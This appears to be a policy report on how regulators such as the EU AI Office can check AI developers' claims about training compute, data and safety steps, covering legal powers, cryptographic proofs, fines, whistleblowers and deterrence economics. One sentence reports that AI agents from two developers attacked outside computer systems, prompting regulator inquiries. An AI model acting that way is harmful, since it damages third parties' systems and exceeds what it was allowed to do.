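# Checking AI developers' training claims when the regulator can inspect, see secrets and punish

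## What developers tell regulators about training, and what could be false

Companies that build large AI models increasingly have to tell public authorities how much computation they used to train a model, what data they trained it on and what safety steps they took before release. These statements are training claims. They are hard to check because training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and nobody can tell how the weights were produced by looking at them. Authorities therefore have to rely on the developer's records, staff testimony, physical evidence such as chips and electricity bills, and a growing set of technical methods, some of them cryptographic, that tie a record to the model it describes.

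Researchers designed many of those devices for a verifier in a weak position, such as a state that cannot enter its rival's data centres or take the rival to court. A domestic regulator is better placed. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had the power since 2 August 2026 to request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). How much cryptography such a regulator needs depends on which lies developers are likely to tell it.

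### A figure just below the line

Suppose a developer is about to train a language model and expects the training to take 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP could pose systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will exceed that threshold. It will usually know early, because companies allocate their computing resources before training starts (Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by DATUREX GmbH, a German data-protection firm). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers know roughly one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. It recommends that the notification give the number and type of chips, the length of training, the share of the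 chips' capacity the developer expects to use, and the model's basic design, so that officials can redo the calculation.

Now suppose the developer writes down 9 × 10^24 instead, which looks equally plausible on paper. It then has no duty to notify. The number goes into the technical documentation that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep, and officials may never ask for it. The developer also avoids the higher class's duties to evaluate the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack.

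A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second need about 29 days to perform 10^25 of them. Lawmakers count operations because the total roughly tracks what a model can do and what it cost, and because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can verify the total without seeing the model's design, for instance through the company that rents out the chips. They concede that the measure becomes less useful over time, since better algorithms keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation.

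### The stages of a training run

Before the main training run, the developer gathers and filters data, then trains small models to decide the design of the large one. Erben and colleagues place these scaling experiments two to six weeks before training. Pre-training then typically lasts two to six months. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights step by step to make it better at predicting the next word or fragment of a word. At intervals, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights.

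A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of model answers, including examples of refusing dangerous requests. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces its own answers, a scorer rates them, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to favour answers that score well. The scorer may be a program that checks a mathematical result or another AI model that stands in for human judges. These later stages can involve many steps. The Allen Institute for AI, which published its training recipe for Tülu 405B, used a related method called direct preference optimisation. It had outside models and Tülu itself answer a set of prompts, used a separate model to grade the answers, paired useful answers with less useful ones, and trained Tülu to prefer the useful ones. Each step produces files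 that a regulator might want to see.

During and after training, staff or outside evaluators test checkpoints by questioning them about dangerous subjects, trying to break their safeguards and measuring their skills. Filtering the data, fine-tuning for safety and testing before release are safety stages, meaning development steps intended to reduce risk.

Training stages differ so much in size that a developer could leave out a whole stage and barely change its reported compute total. From published figures for Meta's Llama 3 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 used in pre-training. However, the share used for post-training, which covers every stage after pre-training, is growing. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly a fifth of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mostly to improve the model's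 reasoning.

### Six false claims and who gains from them

Understating compute, the lie in the opening case, has the plainest motive, which is to avoid the duties that apply above the threshold. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security, describes a second motive that applies even where no threshold is near. Frontier training is experimental, and a developer under competitive pressure may not want to disclose how much extra training and how many unplanned changes it took to get a working product.

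A developer can also not declare a training run at all, which lets it avoid every obligation for that run and leaves the regulator with no figure to dispute. Erben and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from under-reporting because officials have to find out who has access to enough chips before they have any document to examine. A developer can hide a run by splitting the work among several cloud companies, so that none of them sees a suspiciously large job.

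Developers have several motives to give false accounts of their training data. Training on copyrighted books or private records exposes a company to lawsuits. Training on the questions of a safety test, or on close copies of them, raises a model's score, and Aguirre and Millet report persistent concern that suppliers may do this. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, but many have not. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal requests that the AI Office sent in late August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not joined its informal talks on compliance. A false summary is much harder to notice than a missing one, and *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) doubts that existing privacy and consumer-protection agencies have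 the AI expertise to investigate complaints about misleading disclosures.

Officials can compare what a company tells them with what it tells others. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, the lawyers Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies that American state laws now require transparency reports and training-data summaries, which anyone can compare with what a company tells investors and customers. A developer may want its model to seem less capable to a regulator and more capable to shareholders, but it has to keep the two accounts consistent.

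Skipping or shortening a safety stage saves time and staff, and it frees chips for work that brings in money. *Don't Trust the Process*, a 2026 paper on AI accountability, argues that because responsible development takes time and resources, competition may lead a company to overstate how much of it was done. A shortened stage is harder for an inspector to catch than a skipped one. A company that planned safety fine-tuning on 100,000 examples and stopped after 10,000 has real logs, a real checkpoint and engineers who can truthfully say that the stage took place.

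The model that passes the tests may also differ from the one that customers get. Aguirre and Millet describe an auditor who correctly certifies that a model has some property, after which the developer deploys a different model and users cannot tell. A developer might do this because a more obliging model would sell better than the cautious one that passed, or because engineers improved the model after testing and nobody wants to spend weeks testing it again. European practice makes this gap easy to overlook, because one "model" covers many sets of weights. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run and counts the same provider's later development as part of it.

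The last false claim concerns the records themselves. A developer that kept poor notes may respond to a formal request with a deadline by writing the missing log and backdating it. Some developers who do this will be hiding only poor record-keeping. But a developer that tells any other lie on this list will eventually need false records to support it. For example, a company that understated its compute in March must have logs that match that figure when an inspector asks for them in September.

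### Mistakes that look like lies

A developer can report a wrong compute figure honestly. Developers estimate compute either from the hardware (how many chips, for how long, how busy) or from the model and its data, and Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two even when nobody cheats. The false figure in the opening case was too low by a factor of 1.4, so it would look like ordinary disagreement between the methods. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as implausible if it were more than tenfold. The lie that benefits a developer most, moving a model from just above the line to just below it, is also among the smallest, which makes it hard for a regulator to detect.

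Claims can also be wrong for other innocent reasons. A notification filed before training relies on forecasts of how busy the chips will be and how often they will fail. Definitions can be ambiguous, so a developer that paid to use another company's model to grade its training answers may sincerely believe that the grading does not count towards its own total. A test report can also name the wrong checkpoint because somebody copied the wrong line.

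A false claim is a lie rather than an error if somebody at the company knew it was false. Evidence of that knowledge is in internal messages, planning documents, dashboards that showed a different number, and engineers' memories. A mathematical proof about a training run can't provide this evidence, because it can establish at most that a stated fact is true. An investigator who can demand documents and question people can look for it directly, which suggests that a regulator's tools will differ from a cryptographer's.

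### What outsiders can check

Without a regulator's powers, outsiders can verify few of the claims developers publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports an audit of 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model creators. The audit checked whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released alongside it, with a purpose-built six-field rubric to score how reproducible the claim was. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test procedure was incomplete, or readers lacked access to the setting in which the developer had run the evaluation.

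A larger study from the same conference, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, had similar results. It used a three-point scale to grade 412 claims from 68 model cards (the fact sheets that accompany published models) and 24 reports from the HELM benchmark project. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported. Safety claims had the lowest share, at 26.3%, and 28.1% of them had nothing to substantiate them.

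The two percentages measure different things on different scales, and Chaudhury presents the smaller audit as a proof of concept. A claim that can't be verified may still be true. But the reasons verification failed are informative, because a regulator could remove most of them by requiring the full test procedure and insisting on seeing the evaluation run. Ambiguous wording is harder to fix, because even an official with access to every file cannot check the claim "we tested the model extensively" until someone specifies what would make it false.

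### Provers, verifiers and their tools

In cryptography, the prover makes a claim and the verifier must decide whether to believe it. Here the developer is the prover and the regulator is the verifier.

Soundness protects the verifier by ensuring that a false claim is accepted only with negligible probability. Suppose Anna tells a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time. If she is lying, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is below one in a million.

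A zero-knowledge proof protects the prover's secrets because it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Anna's game has this property, since her friend becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning which ball is red. A developer might similarly prove that the operations in its confidential logs add up to less than 10^25 without showing anyone the logs. The proof would be sound for those logs, but the regulator could not use it to find out whether a second set existed.

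A developer can commit to a file by running it through a hash function, which turns it into a short fingerprint, and giving the regulator that fingerprint early. If it does this with its list of training data on 1 March and produces the list in September with one entry changed, the new list's fingerprint will not match the old one. The developer cannot change the list unnoticed, but the list may already have been false on 1 March.

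An attestation is signed evidence that a stated event happened. A person, an auditor or a device can sign it. For example, a head of testing might sign a statement that her team examined a particular checkpoint on 3 May, so a prosecutor would know who signed it if it turned out to be false.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which software it ran. In an example from the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a developer brings a secret model and an evaluator brings secret test questions. Both inspect the code that will combine them, and each learns only the result. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that enclaves could also certify which system an auditor examined, so that a customer could later confirm that the same system is answering. Aguirre and Millet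 built a working demonstration on a related device, the Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most servers. The demonstration records fingerprints of the machine's basic software at start-up, then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights. As of July 2024, it covered only fine-tuning, needed publicly available data, and had not had an outside audit.

*Don't Trust the Process* explains that researchers turned to cryptographic and statistical methods because outsiders have little access to AI systems, a restriction that companies commonly defend on grounds of trade secrets, privacy and security. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly distinguishes human-led audits, which need some access and trust, from the hardened hardware that geopolitical rivals would require. In the extreme case, the verifier may see nothing and can punish nobody, so it must rely entirely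 on the proof. A regulator that can read the logs has less need of a proof designed to hide them, and one that can fine or prosecute may not need to catch every lie if it catches enough of them. What cryptographic proof can add for a regulator with both powers depends first on what the law lets it see.

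## Establish what the regulator may see and what a false statement costs

Among the laws that make developers account for training, the EU's AI Act has the longest procedure, running from a notification to a fine. The developer in the opening case, which recorded 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.3 × 10^25, would face the Act's powers in roughly this order.

### From the threshold to a fine

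The notification required by Article 52 of the Act must include information showing that the model has reached the threshold. In it, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the developer does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model some other way, it can place the model in the higher class itself. The developer with the false figure does not notify the Commission, so it has already broken the law but has not yet told the Commission anything untrue.

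The false number goes into the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents: the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and the reasons for the main design choices, the origin of the data and how it was cleaned and filtered, the compute used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk must add a detailed account of their evaluations, their adversarial testing, and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. A developer whose false number puts it below the threshold therefore avoids giving that detailed account. If it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, it does not have to write any of this documentation, because the Act exempts open models unless they pose systemic risk.

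Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Outside lawyers may write the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for it. If the figure of 9 × 10^24 in the developer's documentation is incorrect or misleading, the Commission can fine the company for supplying it, on a separate ground from the failure to notify.

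The next power, evaluating the model, is harder to use when a developer has lied. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating the systemic risks of a model in the higher class. A convincing false reply weakens both grounds, because it makes the information look sufficient and keeps the model out of the higher class. The AI Office would first need some reason to doubt the reply, such as a cloud company's invoice or a tip from an employee.

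If officials find a problem, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the developer to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that no further action is needed. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to European competition law.

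The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking a duty, ignoring a request, giving false information and refusing access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to answer requests or refusing access, but those figures match the Act's separate rules for AI systems. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Whether these fines deter companies also depends on how often regulators catch false claims.

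### What an evaluator may open

Article 92 mentions only programming interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may request internal access, source code, the model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, and the Commission can specify the connection speed it needs.

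The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions in the logs and train its next version to answer them well.

Evaluators with this access have a good chance of catching a developer that tested one model and sold another, because they can compare the weights customers are using with the checkpoint named in the test report. The access is less useful for checking training compute, since the weights don't show how much was used and the regulation lists the infrastructure that hosts a model but not the chips that trained it. The list is open-ended, so officials could argue that "employee access" extends to training dashboards and job records, but that reading is untested. A request for documents under Article 91 is a more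 reliable way to get those records.

Developers commonly object that secrets will leak. Article 78 of the Act requires the European Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission's implementing regulation requires outside experts to commit to confidentiality and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The EU treaties also bind them to professional secrecy. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must review the expert's security arrangements and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Providers can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets.

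These rules make a leak unlawful, but they cannot recover stolen weights. A developer may therefore have an honest reason to prefer a method that lets officials check a claim without holding the developer's most valuable files. This reason is weaker for training logs, because a thief could not use them to run the model.

### Who can enter a data centre

In the EU, the AI Office has a power to enter premises, such as the place where a model was trained, under only part of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added this power in a new Article 75a. It covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. A system is a product such as a chatbot, and the model is the trained network inside it. For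 the models themselves, the AI Office has the powers in Articles 91 to 93, none of which mentions premises.

| Power | General-purpose models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes |
| Demand access to the product | Yes | Yes |
| Enter premises | No | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff during an inspection | No | Yes |
| Seal premises and records | No | Yes |
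| Order a company to retain data and documents | No express power | Yes |
| Maximum fine for false information | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| Daily payments to force compliance | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

The AI Office can thus investigate a chatbot more intrusively than the model inside it, although the fine for lying about the model is higher. The same company often makes both. Officials who enter its offices because they suspect that the chatbot breaks the rules may copy books and data relevant to the investigation, but may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Act also covers models, so a compute log they came across during the visit might be usable. An inspection whose real purpose was to find that log would be open to legal challenge, because Article 75a grants the power of entry for supervising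 systems.

Even where the power applies, some national laws require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge can check that the planned measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot demand the AI Office's case file or review whether the inspection is necessary. If a company obstructs the inspection, national authorities must help the inspectors, with the police if needed.

Location matters more than any of this for the largest developers. Under Article 2, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. But AI Office officials may enter only premises in the Union. They could visit a Californian company's Dublin office over its chatbot, but not its training cluster in Texas. For that cluster, they depend on documents, remote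 access and whatever American authorities choose to share.

European data-protection authorities have a broader right of entry for checking claims about personal data. Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them access to the premises and data-processing equipment of a company that handles such data, subject to national and EU procedure. They could use this access to help check a developer's claim that it removed private records from its training data. It would not entitle them to investigate how many operations the training took.

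Under the EU's rules for models, no investigator can yet question engineers about a false compute figure, though that would be the most direct way to learn who knew what. Officials can send the company written questions and hold a structured dialogue with it about its testing and safeguards, but the company chooses who speaks for it in both.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first requests for information in the week of Monday 24 August 2026. On Wednesday 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as confirming that the Commission had used the powers that week. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for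 information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September. Both dates are too late and probably reflect publicity. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, and the Commission gave the press the number of companies on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

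Besides the letters about copyright and training-data summaries, the AI Office asked some developers about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that she wanted to know how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Her list did not include training compute. She said some providers had received no request because the European Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. The Commission calls such technical dialogues its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance.

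Mätzler reports that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". The rules for AI systems define a simple request as one a company need not answer, though the AI Office can fine it for answering falsely. Article 101 makes no such distinction for models, and a company that ignores any request under Article 91 risks a fine. According to Euractiv, though, the Commission follows an unanswered request with another one before it fines anybody. If the Commission works that way, a developer with something to hide does better to stay silent at first than to send a false answer, so officials should treat a late reply as a reason to look more closely.

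In the autumn, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside computer systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this an investigation, but it describes another request for information, a step that Boursorama places before any formal inquiry. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning the two companies. By then, the AI Office had also briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work.

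The requests exposed a dispute about when the Act begins to apply. Some legal experts cited in Punto Informatico say it covers only models on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. A developer that trains a very large model and keeps it for internal use could use the official's answer to justify withholding its training records. The duty to notify is harder to avoid this way because it can arise before training has finished.

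Staffing may limit the AI Office as much as its legal powers do, because officials allowed to read a developer's logs still need the time and skill to do so. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What American law punishes

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how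 far outside evaluators took part. They don't have to commission an audit or publish the training compute, even though the law uses compute to decide whom it covers.

The rule on false statements also covers only some claims. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. A company that claimed to have completed safety fine-tuning but had stopped after a tenth of it could well break these rules. A false compute figure alone probably would not break them, since a number of operations is not on its face a statement about risk. If the true figure was above 10^26, the violation would be the missing framework and reports.

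The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of 3%. SB 53 gives officials no right to enter premises, so the Attorney General would have to rely on general powers to subpoena records. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years.

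A different California law, AB 2013, covers training data and also took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data sets they used, including whether these contain copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. State lawmakers amended it to follow SB 53 closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Attorney General can sue developers for making false statements or failing to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

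In Washington, a comparable duty is still a proposal. Senators Schatz and Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Their bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports. A year-long violation could cost about $91 million. A daily penalty suits false training claims because the developer pays more the longer it leaves the false figure uncorrected.

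Federal criminal law already covers some lies about training. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction faces up to five years in prison, whether or not they were under oath. Section 1519 sets a maximum of 20 years for falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation. An engineer who backdated a training log after federal agents had asked for it could be charged under section 1519. Criminal investigators can search a data centre with a warrant, but to get one they must show a judge probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime, so they can't use warrants for routine checks.

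### Turning a mismatch into a finding

The AI Office might hold the developer's documentation, which gives a figure of 9 × 10^24, and a cloud company's records that point to 1.3 × 10^25. It would still have to show that the developer made the statement, that the statement was false, and that the developer was at fault.

The European Commission's implementing regulation requires a qualified electronic signature on documents sent to the Commission in the procedures it covers. EU law treats this signature as equal to a handwritten one. It links a file to an identifiable person and reveals any later change, but it does not show that the signer checked the contents. For that, a regulator would want an officer's certification, in which a named executive states that she has made proper inquiries and that the figure is correct. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires one for training compute. Without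 it, the engineer can say that he passed on a number from the finance team, and the executive can say that she trusted the engineer. The Commission can narrow this gap by using an Article 91 request to ask who calculated the figure, which records they used, and who approved it.

To prove that the figure was false, officials need the underlying records, and the EU's rules on keeping them are limited. Article 53 requires developers to keep the technical documentation up to date. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market. The documentation contains the total, but the Act does not list the job logs behind it among the records to keep. The AI Office can order a company to retain all relevant data about an AI system, but it has no express power to do so for a model. Asking for the logs early would therefore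 be sensible, because a developer that deletes them after receiving a request will struggle to claim that its answer was complete.

The legal systems differ most on fault. Article 101 covers providers that act "intentionally or negligently", so the Commission does not have to prove a deliberate lie. A large company that submitted a compute total without checking it against its own job records could be negligent even if everyone involved believed the number. The Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in the GDPR strictly in its 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment. It held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the law, without proving that the management knew. The Court has not yet applied this reasoning to the AI Act, but both laws refer to intent and negligence.

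In California, the developer can argue in its defense that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Good faith alone is not enough, so a careful company would go unpunished for an honest mistake, but a careless company would have a weaker defense. Under section 1001, a federal prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a person knew the figure was false. The same gap between two numbers might therefore lead to a fine in the EU and a contested civil case in California, but no criminal charge.

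Honest estimates can differ by more than a factor of 1.4, so a gap of that size would not prove fault by itself. Officials would also need evidence such as a planning document with the higher figure or a change of method shortly before the total reached the threshold. A developer that had to state its method in advance would find such a change harder to explain.

Before it fines a developer, the European Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Ordinary requests for information have no such minimum, and the Commission sets their deadlines case by case. The Commission's implementing regulation limits the reply to 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, and requires it to be correct, complete and not misleading, so a company that defends a false figure with a false explanation breaks a second rule.

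The developer also has a right to see the evidence. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file under strict terms, including any records a cloud company has handed over. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if the harm to whoever supplied it would outweigh its importance for the defence.

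If the Commission closes a case and later learns that it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, it can reopen the case. It has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct was continuous, from the day it stopped. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total, not counting time in court. If the developer sent its false reply on 1 March 2027, the first deadline would be 1 March 2032. A further request in June 2030 would move the deadline to June 2035, and later requests could not extend it past March 2037. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it.

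The Commission can order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A company about to launch a product may worry more about this power than about penalties that require a finished case. Evidence that a developer had skipped the safety stage it described might justify such an order. A slightly understated compute total would hardly be urgent enough unless the model itself looked dangerous.

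### People who know the real number

The AI Office can't question a model developer's staff against the company's wishes, so it depends on some of them coming forward. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a separate channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. Those companies have a statutory right to complain that a model provider has broken the rules, for example on technical documentation. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry. The companies might notice that a model behaves differently from the one in the test report, but they are unlikely to know how much compute was used to train it.

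An engineer on the training team would know the real total. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. An engineer who reports that the total was 1.3 × 10^25 therefore does not have to prove the figure to be protected. The directive forbids employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish people for reporting. If an employer does so anyway and the case goes to court, the employer must prove that it had another justified reason.

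This protection works through the national laws of EU member states, so it is far less useful to an engineer in San Francisco with an American contract. She can send a report to Brussels, but a European court may be unable to protect her job.

In California, SB 53 gives a whistleblower some protection, depending on her job. Its whistleblower rules let employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. They must reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. A safety tester who saw her company shorten a test would normally qualify. An engineer who only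 schedules jobs on the training cluster might not, although she is the one who knows how long the chips ran. She would have to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a public authority, but a breach of the EU's duty to notify is not a violation of either.

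## Decide how much proof is enough

The engineer who knows the real total may never come forward, so a regulator has to decide how likely its own checks must be to expose a false figure. Economists who study law enforcement have a simple rule for this, based on what the developer gains by lying and what it loses if caught.

### When a lie stops paying

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. Let G be a developer's gain from a false claim, F the penalty, and p the probability that officials both detect the lie and impose the penalty. With probability 1 − p the developer keeps G, and with probability p it keeps G but pays F. If it cares only about the average outcome, its expected profit from lying is

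(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF

so lying does not pay when pF is greater than G.

Suppose the developer in the opening case launches its model two weeks earlier because it reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP and skipped the evaluations required above the threshold. The early launch earns it €30 million. Its worldwide turnover is €20 billion, so the maximum EU fine, 3% of turnover, is €600 million, and lying is unprofitable if p exceeds 30/600, or 5%. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a developer that gained $30 million and was fined for one violation would be $29 million better off even if detection were certain. The fine alone cannot deter it unless prosecutors can prove more than 30 separate violations.

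The 5% figure assumes the Commission would impose the maximum fine. If the developer expects a fine of €100 million, p has to exceed 30%. The maximum may also be too low, since 3% of annual turnover is only what a company takes in over about 11 days. A lie that earned the company more than that would be profitable even if officials were certain to catch it.

A regulator can improve these odds by taking away the gain, for instance by keeping the model off the market until the developer has done the missing evaluations. A developer that is caught then loses F and does not keep G, so lying does not pay when p is greater than G/(G + F). In the Californian example, this would make deterrence possible in principle, but only if p exceeded 30/31, or about 97%.

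*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on audits of proposals written by language models, uses the same condition but includes the cost of preparing each report. Forging a consistent set of logs may cost more than handing over real ones. If forgery costs €5 million more in the European example, and a developer that is caught loses its gain, the required p falls from 4.8% to 4.0%. (The paper's printed inequality adds this cost, but its payoffs imply subtracting it.) Officials can therefore deter some lies by asking for records that are expensive to forge together, such as job logs, electricity bills and cloud invoices for the same weeks.

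Officials' mistakes in either direction weaken deterrence, according to Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) economics dictionary entry, *law, public enforcement of*. Acquitting liars lowers the expected penalty for lying, and punishing honest developers reduces the benefit of honesty. If officials who investigate a case wrongly clear a liar with probability a and wrongly punish an honest developer with probability c, the condition becomes (1 − a − c) × pF > G. With a at 20% and c at 10%, the 5% in the example rises to about 7%. Wrongful findings are a real danger with compute figures, because two methods used in good faith can give results that differ by a factor of two.

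Becker also showed why governments are tempted to rely on large penalties. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the product of p and F, and raising F is cheaper than hiring investigators to raise p. Once the AI Office reaches the legal maximum penalty, it can strengthen deterrence only by raising the chance of catching and punishing the lie. That may be the better choice anyway for executives who enjoy taking risks, since in Becker's model such people respond more to a higher probability of punishment than to a proportionally larger penalty. Evidence from other regulated industries is needed to tell whether companies really calculate like this.

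Officials don't have to check every claim equally often. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an authority that sets a separate audit probability for each possible report, either in advance or after seeing all the reports. For training compute, this would mean auditing figures just below the threshold most often. A developer that reports 2 × 10^25 has already accepted the duties a liar would want to avoid. If an unusual number of developers report figures between 8 and 10 × 10^24, officials have a reason to audit that range more often.

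### The same idea in cryptography

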